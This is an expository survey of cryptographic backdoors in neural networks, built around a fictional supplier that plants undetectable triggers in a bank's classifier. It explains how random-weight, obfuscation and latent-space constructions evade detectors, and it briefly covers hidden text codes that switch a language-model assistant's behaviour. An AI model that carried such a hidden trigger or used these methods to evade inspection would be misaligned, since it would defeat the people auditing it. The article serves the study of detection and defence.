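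Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of the two problems is too hard for every polynomial-time quantum algorithm. The assumption has to cover quantum algorithms because the third step uses one, even if the detector runs on an ordinary computer. It concerns only the worst case, which makes the result stronger. A detector that did noticeably better than guessing on Snoogle's randomly drawn networks would give an algorithm that works on every lattice.

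This also explains why existing defences miss the backdoor. Spectral methods detect directions in which the data have unusually high variance, but the layers hardly change the variance. A better spectral test that detected the layers would also be an attack on lattice problems.

To keep the trigger small, Snoogle builds layered vectors with only k entries, scatters these entries over k randomly chosen positions out of d, and fills the remaining positions with ordinary normal numbers. The key then changes only k coordinates, where k can be any fixed root of d. With a million coordinates and a cube root, k is 100, and the lattice problem that protects the backdoor has only about 100 dimensions instead of a million. The theorem still holds because it is asymptotic, but for a network of a given size, a smaller trigger gives the detector an easier problem.

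### Honest training with dishonest random numbers

Snoogle tampers only with the random draws, so it could give the bank a cryptographic proof that it carried out every step of training correctly. The proof would rule out the backdoor only if it also certified that the random numbers were drawn honestly. Even if the bank saw the numbers, no efficient test could distinguish them from honest draws, because the indistinguishability applies to the numbers themselves.

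Cryptographers have faced this problem before. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardized by NIST, the American standards agency, contained a backdoor.

The main drawback for Snoogle is that the trigger is always the same vector. A customer who has one application from before and after doctoring can subtract one version from the other to obtain bk. With bk, the customer can reverse any other decision, although later work found that outsiders can do this without bk. The bank can also use bk to detect the backdoor, by computing the inner product of bk with each gᵢ and finding thousands of values that all end in almost exactly .5. With the signature backdoor, such a before-and-after pair would prove that a backdoor exists but would not let anyone else use it.

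van Harskamp also implemented this construction, on the toy task of deciding whether a point lies inside a circle. The honest network was right 99.36% of the time and the backdoored one 99.31%. Adding the key to the inputs lowered accuracy to 6.62%, while random noise lowered it only to about 50%, so the key really does reverse decisions and does not merely disturb them. The experiment doesn't test undetectability, because a task with so few dimensions gives no protection from lattice problems.

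The restriction to random features is serious because most training changes the random starting weights, and the proof does not establish whether the layers would survive those changes. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it would persist under further training.

### A variant for ReLU networks

The paper sketches a similar backdoor for networks built from ReLU units, to show that cosines are not essential. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The honest network again has a hidden layer of random normal vectors gᵢ. It averages the outputs ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) and approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only value that training sets.

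Snoogle draws the vectors gᵢ from a distribution with variance 1 + θ in a secret direction s and variance 1 in every other direction. The direction s involves fewer than about √d of the d coordinates. Detecting such a direction is a form of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA), which looks for directions that involve few coordinates and in which data vary most. To set off the backdoor, Snoogle adds λs to the input, where λ is greater than 1/θ. The inner products then spread more widely, and because ReLU discards the negative ones, the average rises above the threshold. The backdoor can only change a refusal to an approval.

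The hardness of Sparse PCA follows in turn from the conjectured hardness of the planted clique problem. In a network of n people, a coin toss decides whether each pair are friends. Somebody may then have secretly picked k people and made them all friends with one another. The task is to tell whether this has happened. Cryptographers and statisticians conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so when k is much smaller than √n. Brennan and Bresler (2019) showed that an efficient test for Sparse PCA would also give one for planted cliques.

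This variant is much less convincing as an attack because its trigger, though it changes few coordinates, is longer than the input. The paper considers inputs of length 1 and takes θ to be at most 1, which makes λ greater than 1.

The key is not really necessary either. On an honest network with many units, the average is close to the length of the input divided by √(2π), which is about 0.40 for an input of length 1, so a useful threshold must be near 0.40. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 3, the key raises a typical average to about 1.5. But without the key, anyone can raise the average to about 1.3, even on an honest network, by adding 3 to a single coordinate that was near zero.

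In van Harskamp's experiment, the honest ReLU network was right only 54.62% of the time, barely better than chance. Random noise lowered the backdoored network's accuracy slightly more than the key did, so the result is not evidence that the key works. The ReLU variant still shows that the method of hiding a key in random weights extends beyond cosines.

| | Signature checker | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU features |
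|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's access | Queries only | All weights, training data and random numbers | All weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Planted clique is hard |
| Can a customer make new triggers from old ones? | No | Yes, from one before-and-after pair | Yes, from one before-and-after pair |
| Models covered | Any classifier | One hidden layer of random cosine units | One hidden layer of random ReLU units |
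| What Snoogle tampers with | The network's structure | Random numbers only | Random numbers only |

### Do the assumptions still hold in late 2026?

The signature backdoor needs the weakest assumption, that one-way functions exist, but even that would be false if P equalled NP. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) treats P versus NP as open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If one signature scheme were broken, the theorem would still hold, because Snoogle could use another. But anyone could then make triggers for the networks Snoogle had already delivered with the broken scheme in their checkers.

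In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make encryption faster. The algorithm exploits those regularities, which generic lattices lack. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the main structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the generic ones apparently still do.

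The attack is not practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest current standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm has an advantage only at sizes much larger than those the standards use.

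The random-feature backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, so an algorithm for a special family does not refute its assumption. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and other results in the same work strengthen the theory behind those systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure.

Even if someone extended the new algorithm to all lattices, it would not contradict the theorem. The assumption excludes only polynomial-time algorithms, and this algorithm's running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is faster growth than any polynomial. The extension would still matter a great deal in practice, because Snoogle would need much larger keys and the trigger would be harder to hide. For n = 100, n to the power log₂ n is about 2 × 10¹³, a feasible number of steps if the constants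 were small, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Planted clique has always been in a similar position. In a random network of a million people, the largest group of mutual friends has fewer than 40 members, so a planted group of 300 would stand out to anyone who could check every possible group of 40. There are about 10¹⁹² such groups, far too many to check. But their number grows only as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the number of people, so the conjecture has only ever been that polynomial-time algorithms fail. It remains unproved, since a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The evidence for it is that researchers have not found a fast algorithm, and such evidence can mislead. CIRG mentions that OpenAI recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponential time in the worst case.

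## Can planting be hidden from a detector with unlimited computing power?

The random Fourier feature backdoor stays hidden only because detectors have limited time. A detector that could try every possible key would find the right one. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) construct a backdoor that does not depend on this limit. The total variation distance between their tampered networks and honest ones is small, so even a detector that tries every key does little better than guessing. But the construction works only for a restricted class of networks, and it gives Snoogle a different kind of power over them.

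### Different inputs with nearly the same output

Here the key holder can change every coordinate of the input while leaving the output almost the same, whereas in the 2022 constructions a small change to the input reverses the decision. Suppose Snoogle sells the bank a model that converts each application into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar applicants have nearby embeddings. The bank approves anyone whose embedding is near those of customers who repaid. Snoogle can take one such customer's application and alter every entry to produce a new application with almost the same embedding.

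The network has the form F(x) = g(Ax). The first layer multiplies the input x, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows, and g stands for all the later layers. Every entry of A is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes it. The layer must also compress its input, so m is much smaller than n. Snoogle tampers only with A.

The later layers may neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. For some constants α and β, every pair of points u and v must satisfy

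α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

If A maps two inputs close together, the upper bound keeps them close together in the output. The lower bound stops the later layers from merging inputs on their own, which would give outsiders the same power as the key holder. The lower bound rules out ordinary ReLU units, because they turn every negative number into zero. The construction uses leaky ReLU units instead, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. The lower bound also rules out any later layer with fewer outputs than inputs. This excludes most classifiers, which end in a handful of categories, so the bank in this example buys an embedding model instead of its usual loan classifier.

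Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers between −B and B. Because A has more columns than rows, linear algebra quickly finds a nonzero vector v with Av = 0, and if fractions were allowed, anyone could add v to an input without changing the output. The entries of v are almost never whole numbers, and after rounding, Av is no longer 0. This constraint is rarely a problem in practice, because digital data are usually whole numbers. A pixel in a grayscale image, for example, is a number from 0 to 255.

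### Three conditions and a measure of strength

Definition 6 of the paper again has an honest procedure, a tampered one that also returns a key, and an algorithm Activate that uses the key. Let F be an honest network and F̂ a backdoored one. The definition sets three conditions:

1. The total variation distance between F and F̂, each with all its weights, tends to zero as n grows.
2. For every input x, Activate returns a different whole-number input x′ with ‖F̂(x′) − F̂(x)‖ ≤ δ₀. The largest entry of x′, ignoring signs, may exceed that of x by at most 1.
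3. No polynomial-time algorithm that has all the weights of F̂ can find, with more than negligible probability, even one pair of different inputs with ‖F̂(x₁) − F̂(x₂)‖ ≤ δ₁.

The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀, and a backdoor is considered meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1. If someone with the key can bring two outputs within 0.001 of each other and no efficient outsider can bring any two within 0.1, the strength is 100.

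The first condition is stricter than white-box undetectability because it allows the detector unlimited time, but looser because it only requires the detector's advantage to tend to zero, not to be negligible. The third condition excludes a trivial case that the 2022 definitions allowed, in which the "key" is just a copy of the model.

### Drawing the key before the weights

The construction is easiest to follow when A has a single row, a list of n random numbers. Let z be a list of n signs, each +1 or −1. The signs divide the numbers into two groups, and the inner product of the row with z is the difference between the two totals. For 100 numbers, this difference is typically around 10, but the best of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices of signs reduces it to around 10⁻²⁹. Finding a very good division is a classic hard problem, number partitioning. If A has m rows, the same signs must balance m lists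 at once.

Snoogle avoids the search by choosing z first, tossing a coin for each sign. It then draws each row of A from the normal distribution restricted to rows that z nearly balances, meaning that the difference between the totals is at most κ√n, where κ is a small number that Snoogle picks. Drawing ordinary rows and discarding the unsuitable ones would take over a billion attempts per row at κ = 10⁻⁹, so the paper gives a direct method.

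The key is z, and Activate simply adds it to the input. Multiplication by a matrix respects addition, so

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before. Adding 1 or −1 to every entry may not look like much of a change, for example if the entry is a sum in dollars. The key holder can add 50z instead, and the difference in the first layer's output grows only fiftyfold. If Az is of the order of 10⁻⁸, that hardly matters.

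### Honest matrices have such vectors too

Snoogle's matrices do not follow exactly the honest distribution. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors that balance every row of A to within κ√n. Snoogle could have arrived at A from any one of them, so a matrix with twice as many is twice as likely to come out of the tampered procedure, relative to the honest one. A row of zeros is an extreme case, since every sign vector balances it. If a row has one entry of 2κ√n and zeros elsewhere, no sign vector balances it, so Snoogle never draws it. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the ratio is exactly

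(density of A under tampering) / (density of A under honest training) = N(A) / E[N(A)]

where E[N(A)] is the average of N(A) over honest matrices. By the rule that Minaud proves, the best possible test flags A exactly when this ratio is above 1, that is, when A has more balancing sign vectors than average. Nothing else about the matrix helps to decide how Snoogle made it. If N(A) were the same for every matrix, the two distributions would be identical. If it always stayed within 1% of its average, no test could have an advantage above half a percent.

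The average is easy to compute. For a fixed sign vector, the difference in each row is √n times a standard normal number g, and the m rows are independent. There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, so

E[N] = 2ⁿ · P(|g| ≤ κ)ᵐ

Suppose n = 100, m = 10 and κ = 0.01 in this formula. Then P(|g| ≤ κ) is about 0.008, and its tenth power is about 10⁻²¹. Multiplying by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, gives about 1.3 billion sign vectors that would work as keys in an honest matrix, although nobody put them there. A detector with unlimited time would find Snoogle's z in a tampered matrix, along with more than a billion other keys, all equally likely to be the one Snoogle chose.

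At κ = 10⁻⁹ the same formula gives about 10⁻⁶¹. An honest matrix practically never has such a vector, whereas a tampered matrix always has at least two, z and −z. The unlimited detector can now try all 2¹⁰⁰ sign vectors and flag the matrix if any of them works. It is almost never wrong, so the total variation distance is practically 1.

The average falls to 1 when κ is roughly 2^(−n/m), which is about 0.001 in this example. The theorem sets κ to a constant multiple of that value. So if n is many times larger than m, Snoogle can make the backdoor very precise and still hide it among natural solutions.

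### How far the count strays from its average

Even if its average is large, N(A) could vary a great deal from one matrix to another, so the proof bounds this variation by comparing E[N²] with (E[N])². E[N²] is the expected number of pairs of sign vectors that both balance the same matrix. If the two vectors in each pair balanced the matrix independently of each other, E[N²] would equal (E[N])².

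The successes of two sign vectors are not quite independent, which makes E[N²] larger than the square of E[N]. Vectors that agree almost everywhere tend to succeed together, but such pairs are so rare that they contribute very little. Most of the excess comes from pairs that agree in about half of their positions, as nearly all pairs do. Let ρ be the fraction of positions in which two vectors agree, minus the fraction in which they disagree. Compared with independence, each row raises the chance that both succeed by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). The average of ρ² over all pairs is only 1/n, but the effect compounds over m rows. When m is small compared with n, E[N²] exceeds the square of E[N] by a fraction of about m/(2n).

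The full theorem also accounts for the close pairs. It bounds the distance by a constant times √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes as m grows. For the 10-by-100 matrix with κ = 0.01, the excess is about 5.5%, so N(A) typically differs from its mean by about 23%, and no test can have an advantage above 0.12.

A simple test that adds up the squares of all the entries of A comes close to that limit. An honest entry contributes 1 on average, so the expected total is mn. Snoogle makes each row have almost no component along z, which lowers each row's sum of squares by about 1 on average, so the tampered total is about mn − m. For the small matrix, that is 990 instead of 1,000. Chance alone moves the total by about 45 either way, so a test that flags every total below 995 has an advantage of only about 0.09. The paper's Theorem 4 shows that, in general, the test's advantage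 is also proportional to √(m/n). Unlimited computing power therefore gains the detector very little over adding up squares.

Neither figure is negligible, and a bank with many networks can exploit this. If it had 400 independently built models of this size from Snoogle, the average of their totals would be near either 990 or 1,000, with a typical error of about 2, so the bank could easily tell which. Snoogle can delay this by making n larger relative to m, but the advantage falls only as the square root, so a hundred times as many inputs make it ten times smaller.

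### Why outsiders cannot find a key of their own

Unlike the 2022 proofs, the proof of hiding needs no unproved assumption, but the third condition does. If an honest matrix has a billion natural keys, an outsider could use any of them, so the only protection is that they are hard to find. The random-feature backdoor of 2022 lacks this protection, since outsiders can make stronger adversarial examples against it than its key directly provides.

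*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) studies how hard it is to find sign vectors that balance a random matrix. It proves that an efficient algorithm that came anywhere near the best solutions that exist would also approximate the shortest vector in every lattice. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) includes a reduction from CLWE, the problem that protects the random Fourier features. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, sign vectors exist for κ as small as about 10⁻³⁰, while the best known efficient algorithm guarantees only a κ of about √(m/n), or 0.1. Snoogle's power comes from this gap.

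Suppose an outsider found two different inputs x₁ and x₂ with nearly equal outputs. By the lower bound on g, Ax₁ and Ax₂ would be nearly equal too. Then x₁ − x₂ would be a nonzero vector of modest whole numbers that A maps to nearly zero, and by the lattice results, nobody can find such a vector efficiently.

The outsider attacks a tampered matrix, but the lattice results concern honest ones, so the proof has to relate an attack's success rates on the two. It does this with Rényi divergence, a stricter measure than total variation distance. Even if the total variation distance were only 0.03, an attack could work on 1% of tampered matrices and on no honest ones. Rényi divergence depends on the average of the squared density ratio, so it is sensitive to rare matrices with a very high ratio. The proof uses it to show that an attack with success rate p on tampered matrices succeeds on honest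 ones at a rate of at least about p². A 1% success rate would become at least about one in 10,000, still far too high for a problem that is supposed to be hard.

The guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper. Ignoring constants and a small power of m, the theorem's formula gives a strength of about 10²⁷ at n = 10,000 and m = 100, before accounting for the later layers. In the worst case, each leaky ReLU layer with factor 0.01 divides this by 100, so ten such layers would leave about 10⁷, even if their weight matrices did not distort distances.

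The paper's entry in the cryptographers' ePrint archive lists the assumption as LWE (Learning With Errors), the older problem of which CLWE is a continuous version. Plain LWE uses lattices without special structure, so the quantum algorithm of November 2026 does not threaten it. If someone broke LWE, the backdoor would remain as well hidden as before, but outsiders might be able to find colliding inputs in both honest and tampered networks, in which case the key would be of little use.

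Snoogle also needs control over the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only put false labels into the training data cannot get this kind of exclusive power. A training procedure that can install a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a method for learning that rule, so a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The defender may still have trouble collecting those examples, because access to the weights does not supply them. But the attacker can't choose a rule that is too hard to learn, because then the training would not learn it either. Kaneko found this pattern in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed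 at chance when recovering the secret was a lattice-type problem.

### Clothing images and failed searches

The ICML paper reports small experiments and describes them as a proof of concept. They use an embedding model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten categories. The model's frozen first layer reduces each image's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. During training, a penalty kept the later layers from distorting distances too much. A linear classifier using the embeddings labeled about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. So a network can satisfy the constraints and still learn something useful.

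Adding a multiple of z made the change to an image larger. This could have pushed black or white pixels out of range, so all the images were first made greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. Depending on the settings, an image and its altered version could lie orders of magnitude closer together in the embedding than other images of the same category.

They did not estimate the total variation distance for this network. With n = 784 inputs and m = 256 units, n is only about three times m, and the theorem guarantees very little at that ratio. Ignoring constants, its formula gives a strength well below 1, which would not count as a backdoor. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16 on this layer.

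A second experiment compared a vector planted in a single layer with 100 inputs to the vectors an outsider could find, using three searches for a competitor with entries −1, 0 and 1. The crudest search changes only the coordinate that has the least effect. The other two, Cool and KernelRound, come from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, and each was run 100 times, with the best result kept. KernelRound starts from a vector of fractions that A maps to zero and keeps only the signs. The table gives the length of Az for each vector z, so smaller is better.

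| Units in the first layer | Planted vector | One coordinate | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹. Against Cool, the best of the three searches, the figures give between 2 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁸. Both numbers are large, but they measure the key holder's lead over only three algorithms, not over every efficient one. A lead this large also requires very precise weights. Most networks store numbers with about seven significant digits or fewer, and rounding the weights to seven digits would alone disturb the balance by around 10⁻⁷.

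Snoogle can't make κ arbitrarily small, because the planted vector would become easy to find. The paper also tests LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 inputs. With 50 inputs and 15 units, LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10⁻⁵. The paper predicts that rounding errors will defeat LLL on larger matrices whatever the value of κ, but does not test this.

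They also checked whether the entries in each row of a tampered matrix still followed a bell curve, and a standard test detected nothing suspicious. This is weak evidence, because the test measures only skew and the weight of the tails. The planted vector in these experiments consisted entirely of +1s, so every row added up to almost exactly zero. That is very unusual for an honest row, but the test would not have detected it.

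The layers in the table are not hidden from an unlimited detector. They have the dimensions of the worked example, or more units, and a κ near 10⁻⁹. At that κ, an honest matrix has practically no balancing vectors. The authors acknowledge that the two distributions cannot be statistically close when κ is so small. They think it quite plausible that no efficient test can tell the two apart, but they have no proof.

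At this size, Snoogle has to choose between hiding the planted vector and making it strong. With 10 units and κ = 0.01, natural solutions would hide the vector, but it would score about 0.02 on the table's scale, hardly better than the 0.03 that Cool found without any key.

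## Which honest process should the reference be?

All the white-box constructions so far need a network with a layer of random numbers that training doesn't change, and few suppliers build networks like that. For an ordinary deep network, or one the bank downloads ready-made, somebody has to choose another honest process as the reference. That choice can determine whether the network counts as backdoored, as it did with Plain and Checked.

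Even "ordinary training" is too vague a reference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a backdoor detector on small language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose. The detector scores how unusual the changes in a model's weights are, and its threshold is the highest score among a set of clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the study. In one run it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. The two models were trained honestly, but by a different process from the one used for the models that set the threshold.

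### Training followed by obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues let the honest firm train a network by any method, but then require it to rewrite the network as a logical circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. Snoogle does the same but inserts a backdoor into the circuit before obfuscating it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient detector can tell the two networks apart, even if it can read every weight. The backdoor is also non-replicable, and Snoogle can make the trigger an arbitrarily small change to each input number. None of the 2022 constructions is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

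Obfuscation alone does not give this proof, because a backdoored program does not behave like an honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with their pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret seed of n bits into a string of 2n bits. The program stores the string, and the backdoor opens only for a seed that produces it. Suppose the stored string were truly random instead. There are 2²ⁿ possible strings and the generator can produce at most 2ⁿ of them, so the chance that any seed fits is at most 2⁻ⁿ. If no seed fits, the backdoor can never open, so the program behaves exactly like the honest one and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Since no efficient test can distinguish the generator's string from a random one, the real backdoored program is indistinguishable from the honest one too.

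The randomness in this argument comes from the generator and the obfuscator, so the distribution of the trained weights does not matter. The theorem therefore covers any training method and networks of any depth.

It extends to language models under a further assumption. Suppose the bank buys an assistant that answers customers' messages. Snoogle's version behaves like the honest assistant unless a message carries a hidden code, in which case it behaves like a different model that Snoogle chose. Text has no low-order digits to hold the code, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a method of hiding messages in ordinary writing, which they illustrate with a pattern of deliberate typos. They do not claim non-replicability here. A customer who has one triggering message and knows the hiding method could extract the code and reuse it.

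Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must then contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than networks with a random first layer. The obfuscation guarantee also covers only programs of equal size, so the honest firm has to pad its circuit to the size of a backdoored one. The bank could write this reference into a contract, but this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow for any supplier to use on a network of useful size. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

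They argue that an honest firm would want to obfuscate because weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. Software companies already do something similar, as when Microsoft distributes Office as machine code and keeps the source code private. But the theorem does not apply to informal kinds of obfuscation such as machine code.

A bank that accepts obfuscated files gives up most of its ability to inspect the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues write that obfuscation reduces a reader of the weights to "roughly speaking black-box access", and the signature backdoor of 2022 already defeats a detector with only that access. The bank could refuse such files, but it would lose honest suppliers who want to protect their secrets.

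### A downloaded model without a recipe

Many users have no contract that names a training method. On Hugging Face, a public repository, anyone can publish or download a trained model. These users have no training distribution to compare the model with, so Choudhary and colleagues ask instead whether it is "functionally clean". A classifier is functionally clean if it does its intended job on ordinary inputs and no attacker-planted trigger can steer it to a chosen output. They add that only behaviour matters, so a classifier that matches a clean one's label on every input is also clean.

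Any distribution over functionally clean models may now serve as the reference. Choudhary and colleagues take an honestly trained network and add Gaussian noise to some of the weights in its last layers. The backdoored model has the same noise plus a faint signal in a secret direction. If the noised copies are clean, a detector that never flags a clean model must pass all of them, so it must also pass any backdoored model it cannot distinguish from them.

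Two things need proof. The first is that noise does not change the network's decisions, and this proof uses the margin condition. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If those scores are 8 and 5, the margin is 3, and noise that changes each score by less than 1.5 cannot change which class is picked. In general, the proof requires a margin of at least some γ on nearly all ordinary inputs, and noise that changes each score by less than γ/2.

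The proof must also show that the signal stays hidden. A detector that knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by the noise level. The result is standard normal for a noised copy, but for a backdoored model it has variance 1 + θ in one secret direction that involves few coordinates, and variance 1 in all orthogonal directions. Telling these apart is Sparse PCA, the problem behind the ReLU backdoor of 2022. Conversely, a good detector would solve Sparse PCA, since one could scale the problem's samples, add them to the weights of a trained network, and run the detector on the result. When the attack alters several layers, the proof exchanges them one at a time and adds up the detector's advantage at each step.

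The theorem guarantees only that the advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, not how fast. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the advantage cannot be negligible in the cryptographic sense, because Sparse PCA can be solved in less than exponential time.

### Nine sets of networks

The experiments use a small convolutional network called ConvNet, ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which applies the design of language models to images. They cover three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on more than 93% of images with every architecture. On the other two collections, the average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 95.5%.

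Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten noised networks of each kind. The mean advantage was 0.12, which they call close to random guessing. It may be no better than guessing, because they measure advantage as the absolute difference between the two flagging rates, which is above zero on average even by chance. A detector that flags 30% of all models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16 with ten models on each side. The detector UNICORN flagged nine of ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks on SVHN and four of ten noised ones, but ten models of each type are too few for this to be strong evidence.

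Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test and does better. The paper reports that backdooring lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but its results range from 0.2 points for one Vision Transformer to 9.1 for ResNet-18 on SVHN. Noise alone lowers accuracy by at most 0.24 points. The noised ResNet-18 networks on SVHN had 94.3% accuracy and the backdoored ones 85.2%, so a single labelled test image gives an advantage of about 0.09. With a few thousand images, a bank could flag every network below 93% and catch most of the backdoored ones with almost no false alarms.

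This does not refute the theorem, because the networks in the experiment are far outside the range where it applies. The theorem requires the signal θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where d is the width of the layer, k is the number of coordinates in the secret direction, and t is the number of altered columns of weights. For ResNet-18, d is 512 and k is 22, so with ten altered columns the formula gives about 17. The reported settings put θ between roughly 9,000 and 26,000. Choudhary and colleagues reply that θ does not grow faster than k across architectures, but the theorem requires it to grow more slowly than k, and three architectures could hardly establish a trend.

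At these settings the signal is strong. A detector that knows the original weights could subtract them and sum the squares of the differences. For ResNet-18, this sum would be on average 19 to 51 times as large in a backdoored model as in a noised copy. The proof doesn't guarantee hiding for the networks on which the trigger works well, as was also the case with the strong backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues tested.

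### Does "clean" assume what it should define?

The definition of functional cleanliness is supposed to depend only on a model's behaviour, yet it refers to "attacker-planted" triggers, and whether an attacker planted a trigger is a fact about the model's history. These requirements conflict if Snoogle deliberately plants a trigger to build a classifier that makes exactly the same decisions as the loan classifier that honestly learned to approve sums ending in 37. Only Snoogle's classifier is backdoored if history matters, but a definition based on behaviour must give both the same verdict. Deleting the words "attacker-planted" would remove the conflict, but then every honest network with a natural trigger would count as backdoored.

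The proof still holds despite this, because it doesn't require a way to tell whether an arbitrary network is clean. It assumes that a network from a benign training process is clean and concludes that the noised copies are clean too. Honest training therefore remains part of the reference, as the source of the weights before anyone adds noise. But a bank with a single downloaded network can't use the definition to find out whether that network is clean, because it would first have to know whether somebody planted a trigger.

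The inference that a noised copy of a clean network is also clean is less secure than it looks. Choudhary and colleagues write that a noised copy gives the same label as the original on every input, but their lemma covers only inputs with enough margin, and in the experiments the labels agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. Even 99.97% agreement would not rule out a backdoor, which needs only a negligible fraction of inputs. The margin condition also concerns ordinary images, not images with a trigger. A direct test is more convincing, in which triggers made for the backdoored networks worked about as often on the noised copies as on the clean originals, for example 29.0% against 28.6% of the time for ConvNet on SVHN. It is also hard to see how noise chosen without a trigger in mind could install one. But even the clean originals responded to the triggers 28.6% of the time in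 that example, so being free of triggers is a matter of degree.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that a reference made of noised weights is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that it need not be one, since the noised copies are harmless and a sound detector must let them pass. That is a good reply for a repository that has promised to accept every harmless model, but a buyer such as a bank can be stricter. If no honest publisher adds such noise, a rule against noised weights would keep out the backdoored models without excluding any honest publisher's model.

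Choudhary and colleagues say that a detector has practically the same advantage whether the backdoored models are compared with the noised copies or with the originals. Their lemma supports this only for tests that look at the model's decisions. A test that reads the weights might well tell a noised copy from an original, and the theorem does not rule out such a test.

Whether the bank could run such a test depends on whether it can get the original model. If Snoogle started from a well-known public model, the bank can download that model and subtract its weights from those of the model Snoogle delivered. If Snoogle trained the original itself and never published it, only Snoogle, the party under suspicion, can produce samples from the reference. The bank would then have to recognise the noise without knowing the original weights.

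### Ordinary training as an unknown distribution

Eggen and colleagues keep ordinary training as the reference and accept that nobody can describe the distribution of networks it produces. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks must represent them differently, so its latent space (the space of numbers its inner layers compute from an image) has a direction that leads from ships to trucks. Their backdoor strengthens the network's response along such a direction, and the trigger moves an image's representation along it.

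They describe detection as a hypothesis test in which the detector has one set of weights and must decide whether they came from ordinary training or from ordinary training with extra variance in one direction. This resembles Sparse PCA, but the hardness proof doesn't carry over, because trained weights are not independent normal numbers and the direction is not random. Because the direction is not random, a detector can estimate it much as the attacker did. If the weights were independent normal numbers, the detector could then tell the two cases apart by measuring the variance along that direction. But in a trained network, ordinary learning may also produce high variance there.

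Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for suitable settings no practical test succeeds. They do not know which settings are suitable, though their intuition is that the extra variance should be small. They prove that in an idealised case, where the weights are independent and normally distributed, their modification produces exactly the intended distribution. A proof for trained networks would probably need a mathematical description of how training distributes the weights, which nobody has.

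The conjecture also assumes that the buyer cannot train clean networks for comparison. This kind of undetectability is weaker than the 2022 definition requires, because under that definition the detector knows Train and can run it many times. A bank with ten honest networks of the same kind would have some idea of how much variance between ships and trucks is normal, instead of having to guess. The comparison would still be noisy, because these directions change from one training run to the next.

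The experiments covered 16 combinations of a source class and a target class, across two architectures and four image collections. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images in the backdoored networks, and it often worked on the clean networks too. In one combination, tampering raised the success rate from 0% to 89% for a Vision Transformer that classifies blood cells, but for another that classifies tissue samples, it raised the rate only from 96% to 100%. Overall accuracy fell by up to nine points, though it barely changed in most of the Vision Transformers. A detector called Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations, but this is weak evidence about other detectors.

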